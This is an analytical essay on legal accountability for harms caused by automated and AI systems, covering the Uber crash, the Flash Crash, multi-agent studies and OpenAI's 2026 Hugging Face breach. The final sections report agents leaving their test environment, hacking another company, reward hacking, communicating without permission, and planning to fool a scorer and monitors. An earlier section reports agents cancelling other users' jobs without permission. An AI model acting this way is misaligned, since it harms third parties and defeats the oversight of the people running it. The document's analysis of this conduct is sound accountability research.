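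The common law develops through judgments, and companies can prevent judgments by settling. Uber settled, so no civil court decided whether its braking rules were negligent. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million offer, *Benavides* would have produced no verdict either. Abraham and Sharkey's approach also assumes that claimants can get the evidence they need, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to hire an expert to recover data that Tesla had said it did not have.

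Selbst is more worried about AI that advises a person who then makes the decision. A negligence claim needs someone who was careless. But many of these tools are useful because they find patterns people can't see, so even a careful user will find it hard to recognise a mistake. Selbst fears AI could reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims with nobody to sue.

Suppose that doctors working alone wrongly send home 20 of every 1,000 patients, ten of them through carelessness. With an AI tool, they wrongly send home 12, each time because a careful doctor followed advice that seemed sound. Eight fewer patients are harmed, but none of the 12 can sue a doctor for carelessness, whereas ten patients could before.

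The two crashes don't test this argument very well, because both drivers were looking away from the road. Selbst treats the AI in autonomous vehicles as a special case that humans can reliably oversee. Research on complacency makes that reliability doubtful, but anyone who is watching can at least see that a car is heading for a pedestrian, whereas a doctor can't tell by looking at a patient that a prediction about her is wrong.

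A product liability claim might still help the 12 patients if they could show that the tool was defective. But it is hard to call a tool unsafe when it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, unless someone can point to a better tool. Selbst also objects to relying on such claims where professionals owe their own duty of care, because a doctor could then escape that duty by buying a more sophisticated computer.

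Selbst concludes that negligence law may not adapt unless legislators require AI to be interpretable and transparent, and that other kinds of regulation may be better at preventing uncompensated losses. Interpretability would restore a negligence claim only where the user could have spotted the mistake from the explanation, and the hospital studies give mixed evidence on how often that happens. It would be little help to someone in Vasquez's position, because nobody can read an explanation in the 1.2 seconds that remained after the software detected the emergency.

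Abraham and Sharkey may therefore be right about many crashes, while Selbst is right about much medical and financial advice. Abraham and Sharkey themselves doubt that one rule will suit every kind of AI, and they think the larger difficulty is deciding where to apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special scheme created by legislators.

### What a log can show and what it leaves out

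Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. Neither phone was in the camera's view, so the recordings could not prove what she was looking at. An explanation of the driving software would not have helped settle any of this, because it would have covered only how the software turned sensor readings into labels and predictions.

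The log also needed interpreting. It listed the system's changing labels for Herzberg, but investigators had to learn separately that the system discarded her earlier positions when it changed the label. Without this system explanation, the label changes might have looked harmless. A legal duty to provide such explanations would have been useful, and Uber could have met it by describing rules its engineers had chosen.

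The log could not show why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB attributes the mistake in one place to the absence of a crosswalk, but elsewhere says the software could identify pedestrians and did not expect them to cross outside crosswalks. That would explain the wrong prediction but not the wrong label. A faithful explanation of the decision might have settled why the software mislabelled her. If it had shown, for example, that the bicycle hid the outline of her body, engineers would have known to check how the software handled pushchairs and wheelchairs too. The explanation could also matter in court if one company had supplied the recognition software and another had designed the braking, or if an attentive operator had lacked the time to correct the mistake.

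Investigators can sometimes do without such an explanation by running the software again. In a test Uber ran itself, a September 2018 version of the software was given the circumstances of the crash. It recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the test does not show which change would have saved her, but it does show that a safer version was possible within six months. Anyone repeating the test would need the original recordings.

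What investigators can learn therefore depends on what the company chose to record. If Uber's software had saved only its last label, the log would have shown a bicycle first recognised 1.2 seconds before the impact. That would have fitted Vasquez's statement to the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

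## The 2010 Flash Crash and harms that arise from interaction

Uber's log was useful partly because one company's software, in one car, had done all the driving. Harm can also arise when programs with different owners react to one another. Even very simple programs can produce such emergent behaviour, as two online booksellers found in 2011.

### A $23 million book about flies

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory went online to buy an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54. The cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, and the other cost over $400,000 more.

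Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out how the sellers set them. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, so that profnath's copy was slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

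Each round multiplied both prices by the same amount:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If bordeebook had started at $100, its price would have been $127 after one day, $1,078 after ten and $23.4 million after 52. The real price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, probably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

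Each rule can be explained in one sentence, and neither includes a price in the millions of dollars. Profnath's rule would have pushed prices down if its rival had charged only 0.1 per cent more than Profnath, because 0.9983 × 1.001 is less than 1. The spiral depended on the product of the two sellers' multipliers, and neither seller seems to have known the other's.

If a library's automatic ordering program had bought the book, each seller could have said, correctly, that the price would have stayed normal without the other's rule. The library's better argument would have been that neither seller had set a maximum price, a precaution either could have taken without knowing anything about the other.

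### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news explained either movement.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and all trading in it was electronic. Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The timeline below combines those findings, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, with details from a study of the same name by Aldrich, Grundfest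 and Laughlin (2016).

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 p.m. | Share prices began to plunge |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading |
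| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover |
| 2:46 to 2:50 p.m. | Shares in the consultancy Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price |

Waddell & Reed wanted to protect its existing investments against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. Selling in proportion to volume is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers.

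The rule works badly when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, so the program's sales target for the next minute is 9,000. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the target rises to 18,000, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

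Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares or funds that tracked the same index. Many ordinary investors had placed stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. These orders reached the market when hardly anyone was buying. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

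Exchanges later cancelled those trades. But an investor who had sold a $40 share for $18, a fall of 55 per cent, would have missed the cut-off for cancellation and lost $22 a share. To recover the money, she would have had to decide whom to sue.

### Four explanations and four possible defendants

The official report traces the crash to the effect of Waddell & Reed's sale on an already unsettled market. In a 2017 study, Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders also contributed. These firms use programs that trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long.

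"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" uses a record of every completed E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. It classifies 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders made up about 34 per cent of trading on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

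Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' buying and selling stayed the same during the crash. In that sense, the traders' programs behaved as they had all week. An accurate explanation of one of these programs, written on 5 May, would probably still have been accurate the next day and would have given no warning of the crash.

The same records contain evidence against these traders. Shortly before the exchange paused trading, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell sharply again. A claimant could argue that these sales increased her loss. The traders could reply that the E-mini market, unlike the stock market, did not oblige anyone to keep buying.

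CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. A large number of fake sell orders can make other traders expect prices to fall.

In a settlement the following year, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, including 6 May 2010, the CFTC announced. A court ordered him to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up about $12.9 million in gains, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He had also faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He received a year of home detention after four months in a London jail and what the government called extraordinary cooperation, according to the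 Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao admitted to creating artificial prices that day and contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. That is not an admission that he caused the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues think he probably didn't cause it. They examined orders as well as completed trades, to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up in a way that fits his spoofing, but only at prices well away from the current one. On the days they studied, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They conclude that Waddell & Reed's sale and the unsettled market are enough to explain the crash.

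Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, started arriving late at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system marked them as late, and the market began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could no longer trust the prices, or the delays may only have been a result of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

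| Explanation of the crash | Who might have to answer | What a claimant would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A huge automatic sale in a nervous market | Waddell & Reed | That a careful seller would have set a limit on price or speed |
| Fast traders sold when buyers were scarce | The high-frequency traders | That they had a duty not to sell |
| Fake orders distorted the market | Sarao | That the crash would not have happened without him, and that he could have foreseen it |
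| Late price reports drove traders away | Whoever sent or processed the reports late | That the delay was a cause and not a symptom |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and each has critics. Nanex, a market data company, argued that Waddell & Reed's program never placed orders that traded immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite another study that found half of the program's orders traded immediately. The official account is not fully independent of theirs, because it drew on an early version of their study and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

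The Flash Crash left unusually detailed records. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), regulators collected data on 19 billion traded shares and on the best prices for over 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. But researchers saw different parts of the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account had made each trade but did not study unfilled orders, so spoofing would not have appeared in their data. Aldrich and colleagues could see unfilled orders in the data they bought from the exchange, but the exchange does not publish who placed them.

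Nobody studying the crash from outside could see the instructions inside the trading programs either, and an explainability requirement might have helped with this. Aldrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out Sarao's influence, because some programs may have been watching for the orders he placed far from the market price. If each firm had to file a system explanation listing the signals its program used, investigators could have found out whether any program reacted to such orders. Finding none would have largely cleared Sarao of causing the crash, but if many programs did react, investigators would still have had to work out whether the market would have collapsed without him.

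### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers and sociologists were studying this problem long before anyone connected it to AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two features: their parts interact in ways that operators can't easily follow, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Three Mile Island was his main example. The E-mini market had both features, and the five-second pause partly offset the second by giving traders a little time to respond.

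Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts do not guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Legs of its design normally produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software was written to treat such a signal as a sign of landing. The most likely cause of the loss is that the software therefore switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. An engineer could have correctly explained either the legs or the software alone and still missed the danger.

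Explanations of the parts can still be useful. Someone who had read both explanations together could have spotted the problem, as Eisen did once he knew both pricing rules. But this is only practical if somebody has the job of comparing them, and with thousands of programs there are too many combinations to check by reading.

Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer and later a judge, applied similar reasoning to liability in a 1996 article, *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. Courts generally limit liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Karnow thought this test would fail when programs from many makers combined in unpredictable ways, because a court could no longer single out one cause as legally responsible. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also argues that emergent behaviour and long chains of contributors undermine the law's assumptions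 about causation and negligence. Tran adds that even sophisticated risk assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only when systems interact in the real world.

Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without the defendant, Sarao, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen that his orders would have this effect. They say any of millions of actions that day might have triggered the crash.

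However, courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. Spoofing is meant to move prices, so some loss to other traders was foreseeable, although a brief collapse of the whole market may be a different kind of harm. Foreseeability also depends on who the defendant is. The exchange could see how few contracts the fast traders held at any time, and it had evidently foreseen something like this, because it had already installed an automatic pause to stop one fall from setting off another. After 2010, any large seller would find it harder to argue that such a crash was unforeseeable.

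People who say that emergent harms defeat accountability may mean that nobody could have predicted the outcome, that nobody can reconstruct it, or that nobody has to answer for it even after a good reconstruction. These three problems call for different remedies.

A claim based on carelessness is weak if nobody could have predicted the outcome, as with Matthias's lift, even with a perfect explanation. Strict liability avoids this problem. Better records and explanations are the right remedy when nobody can reconstruct what happened. This was part of the problem in the Flash Crash, where researchers still disagreed six years later about whether one man's orders had mattered.

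The bookselling case was easy to reconstruct. If the library could not have recovered its money, it would have been because no rule required a seller to cap its prices, and a more detailed explanation of the two programs would not have created such a rule.

### Nine agents and no one checking

AI agents now often work in teams, so researchers can run the same situation dozens of times and change one thing, which is impossible with a market crash.

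Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

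Nobody could meet both goals. Treating just 27 of the 28 and sending everyone else home would have cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment tested which goal the agents would give up.

They compared an agent working alone with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the lone agent's. That means missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

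None of the agents was malicious or had a conflicting goal. The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group fail to act because each assumes that somebody else will. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than lone agents. Across all five models, the lone agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects. On this measure, the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

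The comparison is statistical and doesn't prove that neglect caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which might have made it more likely to report neglect, though it had to support each finding with a quotation. Teams also generally did worse in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of that gap for only one model.

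An explanation from each of the eight programmers would have been of little use to a patient who was missed, because each could have accurately reported that it had finished its assigned part. The whole team's transcripts revealed much more, because they showed that often nobody had tested the parts together.

The researchers then tested ways to improve the teams. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by about 32 points.

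Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents might behave differently. Still, a hospital that used such a team would have trouble arguing that nobody was responsible, because one organisation would have set up all nine agents and could have appointed a safety lead. The hospital could not rely on having tested the model on its own, because the size of the gap varied unpredictably between models and tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news, at 3 points.

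### When every agent has a different user

Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents work for different people, as the pricing programs did. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement in 77 simulated scenarios, usually running each 20 times. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

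In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs overnight. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team only 30 per cent. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took any action in teams of 4, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16.

Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or cut back another user's job without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better results, so a researcher whose job was stopped might learn that the group had benefited while her own work suffered. She could learn why it happened from an explanation that listed the group's priorities, but not whether another user's agent had any right to do it.

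In other scenarios, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When the facts about each patient were spread over several calls, the Opus 5 team found a suitable slot for the urgent patient and a new one for the displaced patient 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the single agent. Lack of information was rarely the whole reason, since some agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80 per cent of the urgent patients the team missed.

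The results on shared food orders and bookings show that what a log records can change who appears to be at fault. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it had entered the material that agent was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent. If a log listed only sent messages, the agent would appear to have ignored the user, whereas a record of what it had received when it ordered would often show that the platform had delivered the message too late.

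That difference could determine who is held accountable. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran the orders unchanged. Letting only one lead agent pay made almost no difference, at 47 per cent. In the budget scenarios, however, a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value helped considerably.

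Separate agents aren't always worse than a single agent. With stricter instructions about urgent bookings, the clinic teams overtook the single agent, succeeding 95 per cent of the time with Opus 5, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. The simulations cover fairly small disputes, and AI systems helped write the scenarios, but the results suggest that many failures of interaction have ordinary causes that people can find and fix.

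### Records of the whole system and duties set in advance

Simulations can also help after a real accident. Aldrich and colleagues built a model market and found that the risk of another flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available offers to slower traders who buy for longer-term reasons. Their model produces a crash without any fake orders, which shows that a large sale could have been enough. They acknowledge that other models might also fit the data, and a court would need evidence about which of the possible crashes happened.

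Better records could supply some of the missing information. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and the brokers' regulator to create a single audit trail that follows each order from the moment a customer places it until it trades or is cancelled. Such a record combines traders' identities with data on orders that never traded, which the two studies of the Flash Crash had only separately. But the rule covered shares and options and left out futures such as the E-mini, where the crash began, so a record can still be incomplete if its designers define the system too narrowly.

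Lawmakers can also specify in advance who must take which precautions, so that a regulator doesn't have to prove what caused a crash. Sarao was punished largely in this way. Spoofing was illegal whether or not it brought down the market, so the authorities didn't have to prove that his spoofing had caused the crash. He had to pay a penalty and give up his gains, and neither depended on what investors had lost in the crash.

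The exchange's automatic pause worked without any explanation. It took effect when pending orders would have moved the E-mini more than six index points, regardless of who had placed them or why. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares whose prices moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. According to a document published by the CFTC, a committee advising both regulators made further proposals in February 2011 but stressed that they were only advisory.

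The SEC also required brokers with direct market access to have controls that stop faulty orders. In 2012, a software error at the broker Knight Capital caused millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for lacking adequate controls, and did not have to show how every other program in the market had reacted.

Safeguards can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, the rules for individual securities triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses. Some halted funds while their underlying shares were still trading, and others halted the shares while the funds were still trading. This made it harder for traders to work out what the funds and shares were worth. Regulators therefore have to test safeguards as part of the system too.

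It is unusually easy to impose such duties in stock markets because every order passes through an exchange or a broker that the law already regulates. Agents acting for different people may also meet on a shared calendar, a code repository or a shopping site, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a lead. The site's owner could still require agents to read their messages before they pay, or refuse a price of $23 million for a textbook. If the law required the owner to have such checks, a customer who lost money could ask whether they were in place without needing to know why any of the agents behaved as it did.

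## OpenAI's 2026 agent breach and the developer's own account

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. A single company had built the models, set the test and run the agents on its own computers, so it was much easier to identify a defendant than after the Flash Crash. OpenAI also gave an unusually long account, which contains a lot of useful evidence but much less about its staff's decisions than about its models.

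### An explanation in instalments

OpenAI's brief first statement, on 21 July, attributed the breach to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" (quoted in Common Dreams). This means OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure how well they could hack. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report.

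OpenAI published the report on 26 August with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, published its independent investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

By then the explanation of the agents' motive had changed. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before the attack. They believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

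METR's version is better supported, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But a lawyer for Hugging Face could have used either version, since in both OpenAI ran the test and its agents caused the intrusion.

### What OpenAI attributed to the models and to itself

OpenAI treats the breach as partly a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. It identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: they looked for unintended ways to earn a reward (reward hacking), kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

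OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The technical report attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

OpenAI also accepts that its safeguards were inadequate. It had monitors that read models' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

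After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tried to break into computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for customers. These preliminary experiments come close to testing but-for causation because they change something OpenAI controlled and compare the results. OpenAI also thinks that rewarding cheating during training may have contributed to the breach, but this explanation has weaker support. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during training. To test whether the rewards contributed, it would have to train a similar model without them and see whether that model behaved better.

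OpenAI removed some protections because it needs to know how well a model can hack before releasing it, and it can't measure this if the model refuses. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, calling this kind of testing "totally normal". The need to measure hacking ability justifies switching off the refusals but not leaving the monitors off, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect a model's score. OpenAI now requires monitors for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

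A claimant could cite the monitors much as one could have cited the Volvo's disabled brakes in the Uber case. Both companies had a safeguard that would probably have helped but were not using it.

### The decisions that OpenAI left unexplained

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no shutdown |
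| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know the message board existed, although responders had found a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI mentions the advice of 27 June in a single sentence, without giving the reasons for it or explaining why those leaders did not hear of the discovery. It says it is still reviewing its processes.

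A negligence claim would depend heavily on those missing facts. If the on-call staff thought the agents were harmlessly leaving notes for one another, a court might find their advice reasonable. If they knew the agents could reach the internet but still kept the test going to meet a deadline, their advice would look much worse. Emails and interviews might establish which version is closer to the truth, which no analysis of the models can do.

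OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a post published the same day it writes that they "should have". Only the post comes close to admitting fault, and even there OpenAI is judging with hindsight, whereas courts judge care by what people knew or ought to have known at the time.

OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The test comes with standard instructions that companies can change. If OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test environment, it could argue that it took a precaution and the agents disregarded it. An instruction to succeed at any cost would strengthen the case against OpenAI.

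METR could not fill most of these gaps. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, and METR's remit excluded earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and limited METR to quoting 30 passages of raw reasoning.

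METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It praised the company's openness and wrote that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted it had worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR has since called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

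### The argument over "rogue" agents

Many news reports said that the agents had "gone rogue", but experts disagreed from the start about whether they had. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

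Calling the agents "misaligned" or "rogue" could affect who has to answer for the breach. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. If they mainly ask why the agents acted as they did, the answer will be technical, uncertain and new. The company can then argue that nobody could have foreseen the breach, and many legal claims require the harm to have been foreseeable. Nguyen and colleagues would start with what managers knew, which safeguards they chose and why they resumed the tests. They count 64 days between the first warning and OpenAI's shutdown of the last copy of the model.

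They are right that the most useful evidence for a negligence claim concerns people. But their timeline wrongly links METR's figure of about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files to the alert of 27 June. METR counted those agents on a later message board, which began on 8 July, so on-call staff could not have seen activity on that scale when they decided not to stop the test.

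Nguyen and colleagues also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The researchers' testimony could be valuable, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show why OpenAI fired them.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, similarly objects that treating the agents' autonomy as the cause hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they worked. An agent can choose how to do a task because somebody gave it that freedom, which Singh calls "delegated discretion". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make the same complaint about a United Nations scientific panel, whose first brief treated the breach mainly as a failure of alignment.

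In its post, OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", concedes that it "should never have occurred", and does not shift the blame to the agents. It lists weak escalation of early warnings as one of the causes. It also describes disruptive changes, including a pause in part of its training and rules requiring staff to stop an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

Evidence about a model's behaviour can also help the people suing. Cheating grew more common during training, and an investigator could ask why OpenAI measured this only after the breach. It is also unclear whether talk of rogue agents deflects much public blame. In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, people who stressed an AI system's role blamed its developer slightly more than others did. The danger that Nguyen and colleagues describe is greater in a formal investigation with limited time and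 staff, where spending months on why the model acted as it did leaves less time to interview managers.

### The inquiries and what they turn on

Several authorities are investigating the breach, under different laws.

- **A coalition of states.** Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers in early August, as Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced. State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites consumer protection and data privacy laws and asks the company to preserve its evidence.
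- **Alabama.** The state issued a subpoena in August, according to Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The question is whether OpenAI's failure to make its products safe broke the state's consumer protection laws, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.
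- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** The FTC is looking at OpenAI and other developers, as Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports. It generally has to show that a company's practices were unfair or deceptive. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that its chairman refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.
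- **The US Senate.** A subcommittee led by Senator Josh Hawley is investigating. It can demand evidence and propose laws but can't award compensation.
- **Delaware.** The state served a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. It had attached safety conditions to that approval, so it may ask whether OpenAI has kept them.
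- **California.** The state opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena around the start of October and sued on 16 November.

Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by Montana and Florida. None of these inquiries had led to a reported ruling or penalty by early December 2026.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the state's two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public at large, because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The second is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. California wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has been open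 about the breach and is working with the state.

To prove deception, California can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew. The nuisance claim depends on the danger and on OpenAI's knowledge of it. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings of May and June are good evidence for that. The state relies on the models' behaviour, including cheating and deceiving monitors, as evidence of what OpenAI chose to build and test, and it doesn't have to explain why any agent cheated.

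These inquiries might make OpenAI answer for the breach without compensating Hugging Face, which would have to prove its own losses. Hugging Face would at least know whom to sue. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) makes this point about California and contrasts the case with a hypothetical agent that has copied itself to a rented server and has no known owner. Nobody has documented such an agent. If one appeared, finding its owner would matter more than explaining its reasoning.

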